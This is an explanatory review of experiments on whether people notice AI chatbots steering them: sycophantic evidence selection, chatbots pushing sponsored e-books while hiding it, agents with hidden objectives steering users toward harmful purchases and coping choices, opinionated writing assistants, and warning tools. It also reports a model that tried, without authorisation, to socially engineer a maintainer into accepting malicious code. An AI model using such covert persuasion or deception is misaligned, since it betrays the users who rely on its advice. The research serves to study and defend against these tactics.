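Native advertising is paid content that looks like the articles around it, usually with a label disclosing that it is paid. In 2016 Bartosz Wojdynski and Nathaniel Evans had people read a sponsored article on a news page and asked afterwards about any advertising they had seen. In the first of their two experiments, fewer than one in ten identified the article as an advertisement. The question mentions advertising, so it prompts people more than Epstein's does, but only after they have finished reading. In the second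 experiment, the researchers tracked readers' eyes and found that people were more likely to look at a label in the middle of the article than at one above it. Some readers missed the disclosure because they never looked at it.

Choice blindness is people's failure to notice that they have received something other than what they chose. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues in Sweden showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. In three of the 15 rounds, he used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected. Participants noticed 13% of the switches at the time. Including those who said in an interview afterwards that they had suspected something raised the figure to no more than 26%. Many participants explained why they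 preferred a face they had rejected, and some mentioned features that only that face had, such as earrings.

Choice blindness experiments deceive people about a fact by handing them the wrong photograph, so they don't show how true statements mislead. But they undermine an obvious way to find out whether an advisor has steered someone, which is to ask why they made their choice. Someone steered towards a fund may give sincere and sensible reasons for buying it that may have played no part in the decision. However, choosing between faces in a laboratory is trivial, and people may keep better track of decisions they care about.

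### Evidence chosen to agree with the user

An AI system can select evidence misleadingly without anyone intending it to. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) models sycophancy as biased sampling, in which a chatbot gives users real examples but picks those that fit what they already believe.

Suppose a user wants to know whether a supplement works and thinks the chances are even. Studies will be encouraging 80% of the time if it works and 20% of the time if it doesn't. The supplement does not work. She tells a chatbot that she suspects it works and asks for a study.

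An unbiased chatbot picks a study at random, so there is an 80% chance that it is discouraging. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, a discouraging study should lower her belief from 50% to 20%, and an encouraging one should raise it to 80%. On average she ends up at 32%, which is closer to the truth:

0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 80% = 32%

A sycophantic chatbot picks a study as if her suspicion were correct, so there is an 80% chance that it is encouraging. If she thinks it chose at random, her belief rises on average to 68%:

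0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 20% = 68%

After five such studies, four of them encouraging, she will be more than 98% sure that the supplement works. Another user who began by suspecting that it doesn't work would become just as sure that it doesn't. If half of all users start with each suspicion, their average belief that it works stays at 50%, so they have become confident without learning anything, as a group, about the supplement.

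Batista and Griffiths prove this result for any number of hypotheses. The user in their model has no wish to be proved right and handles each piece of evidence correctly. Her only mistake is assuming that the chatbot chose the evidence without regard to her opinion. If she knew how it chose, she would realise that the studies were uninformative and stay at 50%.

The researchers tested the idea with a version of a puzzle from 1960. They told 557 people that the numbers 2-4-6 followed a rule, and asked them to guess the rule and say how likely they were to be right. In each of two more rounds, a chatbot built on GPT-5.1 gave them another sequence and they guessed again. The rule was that all three numbers are even. Someone who guessed "numbers going up by two" might see 8-10-12, which fits both that guess and the true rule, or 2-8-14, which fits only the true rule.

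| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| At random from even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions about choosing | 5.9% | +5.4 |

In a fifth group, the researchers told the chatbot to be enthusiastic about the person's ideas but didn't tell it how to choose sequences, and 11.8% of the group found the rule.

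The uninstructed chatbot produced much the same results as the one told to confirm people's guesses. The rate of discovery with it was a fifth of the rate with random sequences. Most people in the random group also failed, but they lost confidence in their guesses, so they knew that they had failed. That group's confidence figure is less certain, because more of its members quit before giving a final rating. The difference in discovery rates between fitting and contradicting sequences could be due to chance.

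The puzzle took a few minutes and participants didn't care about the answer, so the size of the effect may not carry over to questions about health or politics. The experiment also measured confidence rather than suspicion, though a person who grows more confident with each reply has little reason to suspect the replies.

### Why checking each statement fails

A client who checked the broker's claims would find that the fund did beat the market for three years and that some clients did stay. An honest broker recommending a good fund might have said the same. If the client judges advisors only by whether their statements are true, both brokers pass, and her d′ for telling them apart is zero however carefully she checks. To distinguish them, she needs information that the slanted broker left out.

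Asking a direct question is one way to get information an advisor has left out. Rogers and colleagues describe a simulated sale of a computer with a faulty hard drive, in which sellers never told buyers about the fault unless the buyers asked a direct question. When asked, sellers were far more likely to admit it, though some lied. The client in the example did ask, but she would also have to notice that "It's beaten the market three years running" is neither a yes nor a no, and ask again. The broker would then have to choose between telling the truth and lying. In the imaginary car sale, 45% of sellers told the truth when the only alternative was a lie, compared with 29% when they could also mislead buyers with true statements. If the broker lies, he has made a false statement that the client can check.

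She can also ask which options he left out and how he chose the ones he mentioned. Enke's hint suggests that just remembering to think about missing information helps. But the broker would also be selecting what to include in his answer, so a list he doesn't control is better. A table of all comparable funds, sorted by fee, would show her how his fund's fee compares. A traveller in the Paris experiment could have sorted every hotel in the area by rating before reading the chatbot's descriptions.

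A user can withhold her opinion from a sycophantic chatbot so that it has nothing to agree with. People often reveal their opinion without realising it, for example by searching for "caffeine health risks" when they want to know about caffeine's health effects in general. Asking for counterexamples may help less than asking a neutral question. In the number puzzle, people were less likely to discover the rule when shown sequences chosen to contradict their guesses than when shown random ones, perhaps because a sequence like 2-8-14 rules out "going up by two" but still fits "going up in equal steps".

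Another test is to ask the opposite question in a new conversation. Batista and Griffiths point out that a chatbot may agree with a user who asks whether films are getting longer, and also with one who asks whether they are getting shorter. Contradictory answers like these reveal sycophancy. The test could miss bias caused by a commission, because the chatbot might recommend the same hotel whichever way the traveller asked.

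## How often do people notice when an AI advisor steers them?

Many people follow a chatbot's advice about their own lives. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial run largely by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body. A representative sample of 2,302 people in Britain each talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes, most of them about a problem with their health, career or relationships. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed GPT-4o's advice. An August 2026 version of the paper extends the trial to 6,474 people and two more models, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 3 Pro. According to a Japanese summary, ぱふぅ家のホームページ's *AIに人生相談した結果？* (2026), 75% to 79% of those who discussed a problem in the larger trial said they had followed the advice.

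These figures overstate how much the advice changed what people did. In a control group that talked to a chatbot about their hobbies, 55.4% also said they had followed its advice. Someone who already planned to see a doctor could truthfully say she followed the chatbot's advice to see one.

Although Luettgau and colleagues had told participants to treat the advice with caution, 64% of those with the most severe problems in the larger sample followed it, as did more than 65% of those who received high-stakes advice.

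The trial measured reliance on honest advice. A separate model screened every reply and replaced any that looked harmful, so participants usually had good reason to follow the advice. A chatbot with a hidden aim could exploit the same reliance.

People do not accept everything a chatbot advises, though. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which few people adopted badly justified moral advice from an AI system. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Cheung (2026) had people decide on a donation after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person or getting no advice. On average, they rated the chatbots as more trustworthy, convincing and sycophantic than the human advisors, but donations did not differ between the three groups.

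### Steering readers towards sponsored books

Salvi and colleagues measured both how far a chatbot steered people and how many of them noticed. In January and February 2026, 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books chose one from a catalogue of 5,495 real Kindle titles, believing they would receive it. (The researchers later found that they could not send the books, and paid people the price instead.)

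Software randomly picked a fifth of the books shown to each person and treated them as sponsored. The sponsored books therefore suited readers no better than the others, and without any influence, readers should have chosen a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

Some participants used an ordinary search engine that put sponsored books at the top of each page without labeling them. Others talked to a chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. The remaining three groups used a chatbot instructed to persuade them to take a sponsored book. In one of these groups, the researchers also warned people that the chatbot would promote some books, and labeled those books "Sponsored". In another, they told the chatbot to conceal what it was doing.

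| Group | Chose a sponsored book | Reported any bias | Share of books they named that were sponsored | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 11.7% | 24.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 10.7% | 37.6% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot persuades | 61.2% | 22.3% | 80.1% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot persuades, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 87.3% | 35.1% |
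| Chatbot persuades and conceals it | 40.7% | 14.6% | 68.0% | 9.5% |

Putting sponsored books first made little difference, whether people searched or chatted, but persuasion made a large difference. The researchers randomly assigned each chatbot user to one of five models (Qwen3 235b, DeepSeek v3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2) and found no significant differences between them, so the effect does not depend on one company's product.

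### Most people did not notice any bias

Detection accuracy is the percentage of the books a reader named that were sponsored. Any reader who reported no bias scored zero. A reader who named two books, one of them sponsored, scored 50%. A reader who named only one book, which was sponsored, scored 100% even if the chatbot had also pushed three others.

A group's score is the share of people who reported bias multiplied by those people's average score. For the chatbot that persuaded without labels or concealment:

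22.3% × 80.1% = 17.9%

The score was low mainly because few people reported any bias. Only 90 of the 404 people in this group did, but those 90 mostly knew which books the chatbot had favoured. If everyone had noticed the bias and identified the books as well as those 90 did, the score would have been about 80%.

Inexperience with AI is an unlikely explanation, because three quarters of all participants used AI assistants at least a few times a week.

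The chatbot that only put sponsored books first provides a rough false alarm rate. About 11% of its users reported bias, although it had hardly influenced anyone's choice. Those users were not much better than chance at naming the sponsored books, and there were only 43 of them. Taking their 10.7% as the false alarm rate gives, for the persuading chatbot:

d′ = z(22.3%) − z(10.7%) = −0.76 − (−1.24) = 0.5

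For the chatbot that concealed its persuasion, d′ is about 0.2, and its users did not report bias significantly more often than users of the neutral chatbot. The average judge in a lie-detection experiment also has a d′ of about 0.2, so readers in the e-book experiment were no worse at telling a persuasive chatbot from a neutral one than those judges are at telling lies from truth. The readers were much more reluctant to report a problem, though, with a response bias of about +1.0 compared with +0.2 for the judges. Like Carla in the earlier example, most of them needed strong evidence before they would say that anything was wrong.

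This calculation probably understates their sensitivity a little. The neutral chatbot did favour sponsored books by listing them first, so some of the people who accused it were right.

The result for the labelled group is harder to interpret. A warning and visible labels told everyone in it that the chatbot was promoting certain books, yet 60% reported no bias. Some may have thought that a labelled advertisement is not biased. Salvi and colleagues suggest instead that people saw the labels but did not connect them with the chatbot's arguments.

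### What concealment costs the seller

Concealing the persuasion made it much weaker. Compared with the neutral chatbot, the persuading chatbot raised the share of people choosing sponsored books by 34 percentage points, and the concealing one raised it by only 14. Concealment thus removed about 60% of the effect, while reducing the share of people who reported bias from 22% to 15%. Even so, people using the concealing chatbot chose sponsored books about twice as often as chance. A shop that loses little when customers notice bias would sell more without concealment, but one that fears a scandal might accept the weaker effect.

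To see how the chatbots persuaded people, the researchers had three other language models label the techniques in each book description, and counted a technique only when all three agreed. The persuading chatbots almost always praised sponsored books in superlative or emotional language, and rarely did so for other books. They gave the other books flat descriptions and added caveats to them much more often. They also wrote an average of 67 more words about each sponsored book.

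Outright falsehoods were rare, so a reader who looked for them would have found little to object to. Claims that contradicted the catalogue, such as an inflated rating or an invented award, were only 3 percentage points more common for sponsored books, while claims that nobody could check against it, such as how critics had received a book, were 43 points more common.

The concealing chatbots did less of nearly all this. Their descriptions of sponsored books were only 29 words longer, and they described the other books almost as fully. They also appealed less often to the reader's own tastes. Adjusting for differences in technique and language shrank the gap in persuasion between the two chatbots from 20.5 points to 1.7, so concealment consisted mostly of persuading less.

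Readers were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot had played down the alternatives by adding caveats or describing them flatly. Extra praise for sponsored books was not linked to readers' choices, but nearly every conversation contained it, so there was little variation to analyse. The models also chose their techniques in response to each reader, so these links may not be causal. If they are, the most effective steering was in the descriptions of books the readers did not choose, where they had little reason to look for it.

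### How people reacted to the truth

Participants could keep the book they had chosen or take a dollar instead. The researchers then told them about the experiment, showed them which books were sponsored and let them decide again.

Among people with the persuading chatbot, the share keeping their book fell from 37.6% to 32.4%. In this group, 26 people switched from the book to the dollar, about one in six of those who had first kept the book, and five switched the other way. The share also fell by about 5 points in the other two persuasion groups, by 3 points with the neutral chatbot, and by an insignificant 1 point with the search engine.

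Most people who had kept their book still wanted it, and Salvi and colleagues conclude from this that the chatbots created genuine conviction. The test is too weak to establish that. People could not exchange the book for another, so someone might keep a sponsored book worth more than a dollar to her and still wish she had chosen differently. Also, more than 60% had already taken the dollar, and learning the truth gave them no new reason to change their minds.

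People in the labelled group had known from the start that the chatbot was promoting books, but the explanation afterwards put them off as much as it did people who had not known. They apparently learned something from it that the labels had not conveyed. Before the explanation, all five groups were about equally confident that their book suited them, so readers could not have told from their own confidence whether a chatbot had steered them.

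### Harmful advice about purchases and personal problems

Sabour and colleagues tested steering towards options that were clearly bad for the user, unlike a sponsored book, which may be as good as any other. Each of their 233 participants considered three hypothetical problems, either all about purchases or all about emotional difficulties, such as a quarrel with a close friend. Each problem had four options, one good and three harmful.

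For someone buying a fitness tracker on a budget, the good option met the stated needs at an acceptable price. One harmful option was available only to pre-order and had few or no reviews. Another had unnecessary features and exceeded the budget. The third was cheap at first but required a subscription. In the emotional problems, the harmful options were ways of coping that tend to make matters worse, such as avoiding the problem or blaming oneself.

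Participants rated the options, talked to an AI agent for at least ten turns, and rated them again. All the agents ran on GPT-4o and had the participant's personality scores. The neutral agent had instructions to help. The two manipulative agents would earn 100 points for steering the participant to a particular harmful option, 50 for either of the other harmful ones, and none for the good one. One of the two also had a list of established psychological tactics.

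| | Neutral agent | Hidden objective | Hidden objective and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Purchases** | | | |
| Decisions that shifted to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| People who called the agent helpful | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| People who volunteered suspicions | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
| **Emotional problems** | | | |
| Decisions that shifted to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
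| People who called the agent helpful | 87.1% | 86.4% | 75.6% |
| People who volunteered suspicions | 2.5% | 8.1% | 9.7% |

The paper gives different figures for harmful shifts in purchases in its abstract and its results section. The figures in the abstract are 35.8% for the neutral agent and 62.3% for the agent with only a hidden objective. The table above uses the figures from the results section because only those add up to 100% with the other outcomes.

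A harmful shift means moving from the good option to a harmful one, or from one harmful option to another. More than a quarter of purchase decisions shifted this way even with the neutral agent, so some of the shifts in the other groups would have happened without manipulation. The hidden objective raised the rate of harmful shifts by about 33 percentage points for purchases and 30 for emotional problems.

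The tactics did not lead to more harmful shifts, but more people voiced suspicion of the agent that had them. For purchases, 11 of 38 people did so, compared with 5 of 38 when the agent had only a hidden objective. This difference could be due to chance. If it is real, the agent with only a hidden objective was less noticeable but just as harmful, whereas the less noticeable chatbot in the e-book experiment was weaker. The two results are compatible because Salvi and colleagues told their chatbot to hold back, while this agent was free to persuade as it liked.

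For purchases, 97.5% of people with the neutral agent called it helpful, compared with 78.9% of people with the agent that used tactics, a statistically significant difference. Sabour and colleagues describe the helpfulness ratings as comparable across the agents and conclude that participants were largely unaware of the manipulation, which is too strong for purchases. Some people may have found the advice poor without suspecting a motive behind it, and at least three quarters of every group still called their agent helpful.

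People voiced fewer suspicions about emotional advice than about purchasing advice, although the numbers are small. This may be because a motive is easier to imagine for purchases. A company clearly gains when its chatbot sells a subscription, but it is much less obvious what anyone gains when a user blames herself for a quarrel.

### Advertisements and financial advice

Technology companies have begun testing advertisements in AI products. In an early study, released in 2024, Brian Tang and colleagues at the University of Michigan built a chatbot that worked personalised product advertisements into its replies. The 179 participants struggled to detect the advertisements and preferred replies with hidden ones.

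In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) tested advice on a choice with a right answer. Participants decided how much to pay into a savings plan each period, then chose between two providers whose funds tracked the same index. One provider charged a lower fee on each payment, and the other charged a lower fee on the final balance.

Suppose provider A takes $2 from each payment and 10% at the end, while provider B takes $5 from each payment and 5% at the end. For someone who pays in $100 each time:

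A: ($100 − $2) × 0.90 = $88.20

B: ($100 − $5) × 0.95 = $90.25

The index changes both amounts by the same proportion, so B is better whatever the market does. For someone who pays in $50, A is better ($43.20 versus $42.75). Investors can work this out, but it isn't obvious at a glance.

A chatbot built on GPT-5 mini promoted a randomly chosen provider. Compared with people who had no advice, the share choosing correctly was 23.6 percentage points higher when the chatbot promoted the better provider and 29.3 points lower when it promoted the worse one. The influence was just as strong when participants learned that the chatbot came from a bank with a financial interest in their choice. Human advisors working on commission also steered people, but less effectively. When they promoted the worse provider, they reduced correct choices by 13.6 points less than the bank's chatbot did.

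These results concern choices, but they also suggest that investors had trouble telling good advice from bad. The chatbot influenced them at least as much when it promoted the worse provider as when it promoted the better one, whereas recognising bad advice should have reduced its influence. The comparison is rough because the room for influence in each direction depends on how many people chose correctly without advice.

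### Why manipulation passes for ordinary help

In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) asked 34 people about "dark patterns", a web design term for features that trick or pressure users. The researchers apply the term to anything in a chatbot's conversation that manipulates or deceives, whether or not the developer intended it. In each of 11 scenarios, every participant compared a reply that contained a dark pattern with one that didn't.

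People readily objected when a chatbot broke a strong social norm, for example by posing as an authority or starting sexual role-play. They also noticed apparent commercial motives, requests for private information, overconfidence and unfounded agreement. They often missed politeness, flattery and long-windedness, or accepted them as the way chatbots normally talk. This happened especially when they were concentrating on a task, or when they relied on the AI and doubted their own judgment.

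The manipulative agents in Sabour and colleagues' experiment mostly used pleasant tactics. The agent with a list of tactics most often tried to associate the harmful option with good feelings, in 30% of its replies about purchases and 46% of those about emotional problems. It used guilt in at most 5% of replies. A user who expects manipulation to feel unpleasant would have seen few signs of it.

Shi and colleagues also distinguish noticing a tactic from objecting to it. Most participants resisted tactics they saw as deceptive, but a smaller group accepted or even preferred some of them as comforting, convenient or entertaining. A user in the smaller group might answer "no" to a survey question about bias even though she had noticed the chatbot's tactic.

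People recognize manipulation more easily when they see a chatbot's reply beside a neutral one, because the neutral reply shows what the chatbot could have said instead. They don't have that comparison in ordinary conversation. Participants who compared replies readily spotted intrusions on privacy, for example, but in an experiment described in King's College London's *AI Chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information* (2025), chatbots designed to extract personal information got people to reveal up to 12.5 times more of it.

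### Comparing the rates

The table compares these results with the 2024 experiment by Werner and colleagues, in which a shopping assistant favoured one of two novels. The last column shows how many people reported the same thing about an advisor that was neutral or barely steered them.

| Study | Advisor | How people could report steering | Steering advisor | Comparison advisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
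| Werner and colleagues | Shopping assistant whose seller was known to have a preference | Direct question afterwards, with a bonus for being right | 61% | None |
| Salvi and colleagues | Chatbot persuades | Direct question afterwards | 22.3% | 10.7% |
| Salvi and colleagues | Chatbot persuades and conceals it | Direct question afterwards | 14.6% | 10.7% |
| Sabour and colleagues | Purchase advice | General comments, no question about motives | 13.2% to 28.9% | 0% |
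| Sabour and colleagues | Emotional advice | General comments, no question about motives | 8.1% to 9.7% | 2.5% |

The highest rate of noticing comes from the experiment that gave people the most reason to be suspicious, and it had no comparison group. In the other experiments, most people did not report being steered, whether or not anyone asked them.

The stakes in these experiments were small. The e-books cost $10 or less, and the purchases and emotional problems were hypothetical. Someone choosing a pension might read the advice more carefully but also depend on it more. Salvi and colleagues also asked participants not to look up the books online, which removed one of the main ways people discover deception in daily life.

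Participants also spent little time with the advisor. The e-book study took a median of 11 minutes, and Sabour and colleagues' took about an hour. Over months of use, people might catch a chatbot contradicting itself, or they might come to trust it so much that they stop checking what it says.

Most participants were paid volunteers recruited online. They may have hurried, which would make them less likely to notice steering, but they also knew they were in a study. Participants in the e-book experiment had agreed to take part in research involving deception, which could have made them more suspicious than ordinary shoppers.

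In all these experiments, researchers had instructed the AI system to steer people. *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), an overview by the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a case in which a model used manipulation without authorisation. While trying to solve a cybersecurity challenge, it used social engineering to try to persuade an open-source project's maintainer to accept malicious code. The rates in the table may not apply to such manipulation, where the target does not know that an AI system is trying to get anything from them.

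## Does noticing the influence, or being warned of it, protect people?

Low rates of noticing would matter less if people could resist a push without being aware of it. A warning achieves little if people believe it but follow the advice anyway. Many people did this when human advisors disclosed a conflict of interest. In the e-book experiment, "Sponsored" labels raised reports of bias far more than they lowered purchases.

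Comparing people who noticed the influence with people who didn't is a poor test of whether noticing protects them. In Epstein's election experiment, the few who noticed bias moved further towards the favoured candidate than the rest, perhaps because they had read more closely. An advisor who pushes harder also gives people more to notice. A better test is to warn randomly chosen participants and see whether they choose differently from the others. Four recent projects have done this with AI systems. Warnings helped in three but failed in the fourth, which had by far the most participants.

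### Warnings during the conversation

The Paris hotel experiment tested AI Watchdog, a tool that checks a chatbot's messages for signs of manipulation and alerts the user through a cartoon dog beside the chat. Poonsiriwong and colleagues compared five groups of 30 people. One group got no help. Two read a briefing beforehand on the five kinds of steering, and one of these also wrote an example of a manipulative message. For the last two groups, the dog barked whenever the software detected possible steering, with a warning that named the suspected kind and prompted the user to reconsider the exchange. One of these groups could dismiss the warning, while the other had to type a reply before continuing.

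| Help | Steered messages flagged | Steered suggestions followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7% | 71.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 10.0% | 60.0% |
| Briefing and writing an example | 10.7% | 59.3% |
| Live warning | 4.3% | 53.7% |
| Live warning with required reply | 0.7% | 63.0% |

Ten of the 28 messages contained steering, but the median flagging rate was 0% in every group, and the differences between the groups' average rates could be due to chance. However, people who got the dismissable warning complied much less than people who got no help, and no other group's compliance differed significantly from that of the no-help group. The warning also cut the share of people choosing the more expensive, worse-rated hotel from half to 13%.

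Flags are a poor measure of noticing in the groups with live warnings, because people have little reason to flag a message that has already triggered a warning. The survey afterwards is stronger evidence. People with the dismissable warning had seen about 13 warnings each, yet they rated the presence of manipulative patterns at 3.1 on a seven-point scale, no higher than the 3.5 from people without help. They seem to have changed their choices without concluding that the chatbot was manipulative.

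The warnings may also have made people turn down suggestions in general. At eight of the ten steered points, complying meant accepting a suggestion, so anyone the barking had made reluctant would have complied less, whether or not they recognised the steering. Ruling this out would require knowing how often participants declined honest suggestions. The hotel result is more convincing because participants chose between two hotels, and general reluctance would give them no reason to prefer either one.

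Requiring a reply added no clear benefit. Compliance in that group did not differ significantly from that of the group with the dismissable warning or the group without help. Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest that writing a reply may have used up attention that people needed to examine the message. The software also accepted any text as a reply, so the result is weak evidence about whether careful reflection would help.

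Across all the groups, people also followed most of the suggestions that came with the kind of steering they flagged most often. Of the five kinds, that was the chatbot's claims to human experience, such as remembering the smell of bread. People flagged only 14.0% of those messages and followed 73.3% of the suggestions. With flattery, they flagged 4.0% of the messages and followed 77.0% of the suggestions. They flagged two other kinds even less often, at 2.0% each. These figures don't show that flattery is especially powerful, because nobody received the same suggestions without the compliments, and many of the suggestions may have been good.

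Participants who did better on a test of spotting misinformation flagged slightly more steered messages (a correlation of 0.19), but they complied about as much as everyone else. Participants with more trust in AI complied more and reported less manipulation. The researchers measured both traits after the conversation, so the conversation may have affected the answers.

### Disclosing what the chatbot wants

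Smith and colleagues' tool, DISARM, gives people more information than the barking dog did. It names the tactic in a chatbot's reply and the hidden incentive behind it. In the main experiment, 488 Americans asked a chatbot for advice on a topic they had said they were unsure about. The chatbot was steering them towards a harmful belief. For example, it nudged people who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions.

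About half of the participants used DISARM. After the chatbot's third reply, a notice told them that it could be manipulative, and a short tutorial explained the tool. From then on, a small tag under each manipulative reply showed whether the pressure was emotional, cognitive or social. Clicking on the reply highlighted the relevant phrase and explained how the tactic might be working on the reader and what incentive it might serve.

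Participants rated how true the harmful belief was, from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation. Ratings rose by an average of 15.3 points without DISARM and 3.3 points with it, a reduction of 78%. Some of the 3.3-point rise may not have been due to influence, because the researchers had picked topics on which people gave low ratings, and unusually low ratings tend to rise when people rate again.

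People without DISARM showed little sign of suspicion. On seven-point scales, they rated their trust in the chatbot's good intentions at 5.0 and the bias in its advice at 4.3, compared with 3.5 and 5.6 among DISARM users. DISARM also made people less willing to act on the advice, but it had a larger effect on how ethical or well-meaning they thought the chatbot was.

Few of them confronted the chatbot. They argued with what it had said in 28.4% of their messages and questioned its motives in only 4.6%. They offered no resistance in 40.5%, but that figure includes messages written before the first notice appeared. People who resisted more tended to shift less, but this doesn't show that arguing back protected them, because people who are already unconvinced have more reason to argue.

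### Did disclosure work better than barking?

DISARM's 78% looks far more impressive than AI Watchdog's result, which is a reduction of 25% by the same arithmetic:

DISARM: (15.3 − 3.3) ÷ 15.3 = 78%

AI Watchdog: (71.7 − 53.7) ÷ 71.7 = 25%

But the two experiments measured different outcomes. People's beliefs should hardly move without any influence, so nearly all of a 15.3-point shift can be attributed to the chatbot. People accept many suggestions even from honest chatbots, so only part of their compliance can be attributed to steering. If they would have accepted half of these suggestions from a chatbot that was not steering them, the steering would have added 21.7 percentage points, and the live warning would have removed 18 of them, or 83%.

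Standard deviations give a fairer comparison. The gap between the warned and unwarned groups was 0.5 standard deviations for DISARM and about 0.95 for the dismissable AI Watchdog warning, calculated from the published averages and spreads. The two experiments don't establish which warning was stronger, though. Each person's compliance score averaged several decisions, which reduces random variation and makes a gap look larger in these units, and groups of 30 give imprecise estimates.

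There are still reasons to expect DISARM's kind of warning to work well. A user who knows that a chatbot is meant to push her toward financial risks can tell which way to correct its advice, which she couldn't tell from a warning of "possible flattery". DISARM's tags were also unusually accurate, because the researchers had the chatbot write a private plan before each reply, and the tool displayed the tactic and incentive from that plan. By contrast, about a third of AI Watchdog's warnings were about messages in which the researchers had planned no steering.

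No experiment has yet separated these advantages. Smith and colleagues tested the notice, tags, explanations and summary together, and say they cannot attribute the effect to any one of them. Some participants may also have guessed what the researchers hoped to see. They rated the same belief again after completing a tutorial on manipulation, so they may have hesitated to report that the chatbot had changed their minds.

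### Writing assistants that change opinions

Warnings failed to protect people from slanted suggestions by software that helps them finish sentences. Such software is only loosely an advisor, since it recommends words, but its slant can influence people in the same hidden way. In an early experiment, reported in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant whose suggestions favored one side. This affected the opinions they expressed in their posts and in a survey afterwards.

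*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two follow-up experiments on 2,582 people. Dolan (2026) describes them in detail in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Some of them saw suggestions of about 24 words that favoured testing, which they could insert with the tab key. Their opinions ended up almost half a point closer to the assistant's, on a five-point scale, than those of people who wrote alone. The shift appeared even among the 30% or so who accepted none of the suggested words. Another group, who read the assistant's arguments as a list before writing, shifted less, so exposure to new arguments explains only part of the effect.

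In the second experiment, the researchers recorded 1,097 people's opinions on the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking weeks before the writing task. They told some participants about the assistant's bias before the task and others just after it. Neither warning reduced the shift in their opinions. Most participants did not notice anything wrong. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, roughly three quarters of those who had AI support called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

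Interviews suggest how this happens. Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, had 19 people write about social media with a biased assistant and then explain their thinking while watching a replay. The assistant offered suggestions whenever someone paused for about two seconds, often before the writer had worked out what to say. Writers therefore spent much of their time deciding whether they agreed with a suggestion, and then built on its ideas. They felt in full control because they could edit everything.

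Records of 1,291 writing sessions support this account. Topics the assistant suggested were more likely to appear in the finished essay, even after the researchers accounted for text the writer had accepted directly. Writers could reject a suggested sentence, but that gave them little protection if the sentence had already determined what they wrote about next.

### Warnings about mistakes

*Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) found that a single warning before the task did help. The AI system in the study was not manipulative, since it had no hidden aim, but it consistently made the same mistake. Participants played doctors diagnosing an invented disease from images of tissue, based on whether dark or light cells were more common. The AI system labelled 50 of 60 images correctly and mislabelled the other ten, which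 all had one particular mixture of dark and light cells. Participants then judged 25 more images without it.

The first experiment involved 175 students in Spain. The table gives their error rates on the mixture that the AI system always got wrong.

| What the researchers said about the AI system | Errors with AI labels | Errors afterwards, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of its recommendations are wrong | 13% | 7% |
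| 80% of its recommendations are correct | 20% | 13% |
| Nothing about its accuracy | 29% | 19% |

The first two messages contain the same information, but only the one about errors produced a significant improvement over saying nothing, and only in the later part of the assisted phase. In a second experiment, with 198 people recruited online, some read a general warning that AI systems are fallible and can be biased. They made errors on about 17% of the critical images, compared with about 30% for people without the warning. After the AI system was switched off, the rates were about 14% and 28%, so the warning also reduced the bias that people carried into their own later judgments. But in a third experiment, people who had both the warning and the AI system still made more errors than people who worked alone.

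Participants who got no warning were generally aware that the system made mistakes. In the first experiment, they estimated its error rate at 22% on average, closer to the true 17% than either other group's estimate. In the second, 82% of them said they had detected errors. Vicente and Matute say that people could judge the error rate well and still follow the bias, but group averages don't prove that the same people did both. If the 18% who reported no errors in the second experiment had copied every wrong label, they would account for about three fifths of their group's mistakes.

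### Why some warnings fail

Timing alone doesn't seem to explain the mixed results. AI Watchdog and DISARM showed warnings beside the message, while the writers were warned before or after the task. Sterling Williams-Ceci told Dolan that her team wonders whether people need to see a warning alongside the biased suggestion. But the tissue experiments used a single message at the start, and it worked. A warning also doesn't have to be specific to help. The writers were told that their own assistant was biased and their views still shifted, while a general remark that AI systems are fallible helped the people judging tissue.

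A better explanation is that a warning helps when people have something to use in place of the advice. Participants judging tissue could ignore the label and look at the cells. The travellers could take the other hotel or open its listing, and DISARM users had their own rating of the belief from a few minutes earlier. A writer who learns that her assistant favours standardised testing has no such alternative, because she doesn't know what she would have written without it and the arguments on the page are partly her own. The students who saw a suggested answer that was 50% too high had a similar problem, and warnings did not help them either.

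This explanation also fits one of the AI Watchdog results. Across all five groups, people complied least (29.3%) when the chatbot favoured one of two named options, since they could see the alternative. When the chatbot flattered them and made a single suggestion, they had no other option to compare it with.

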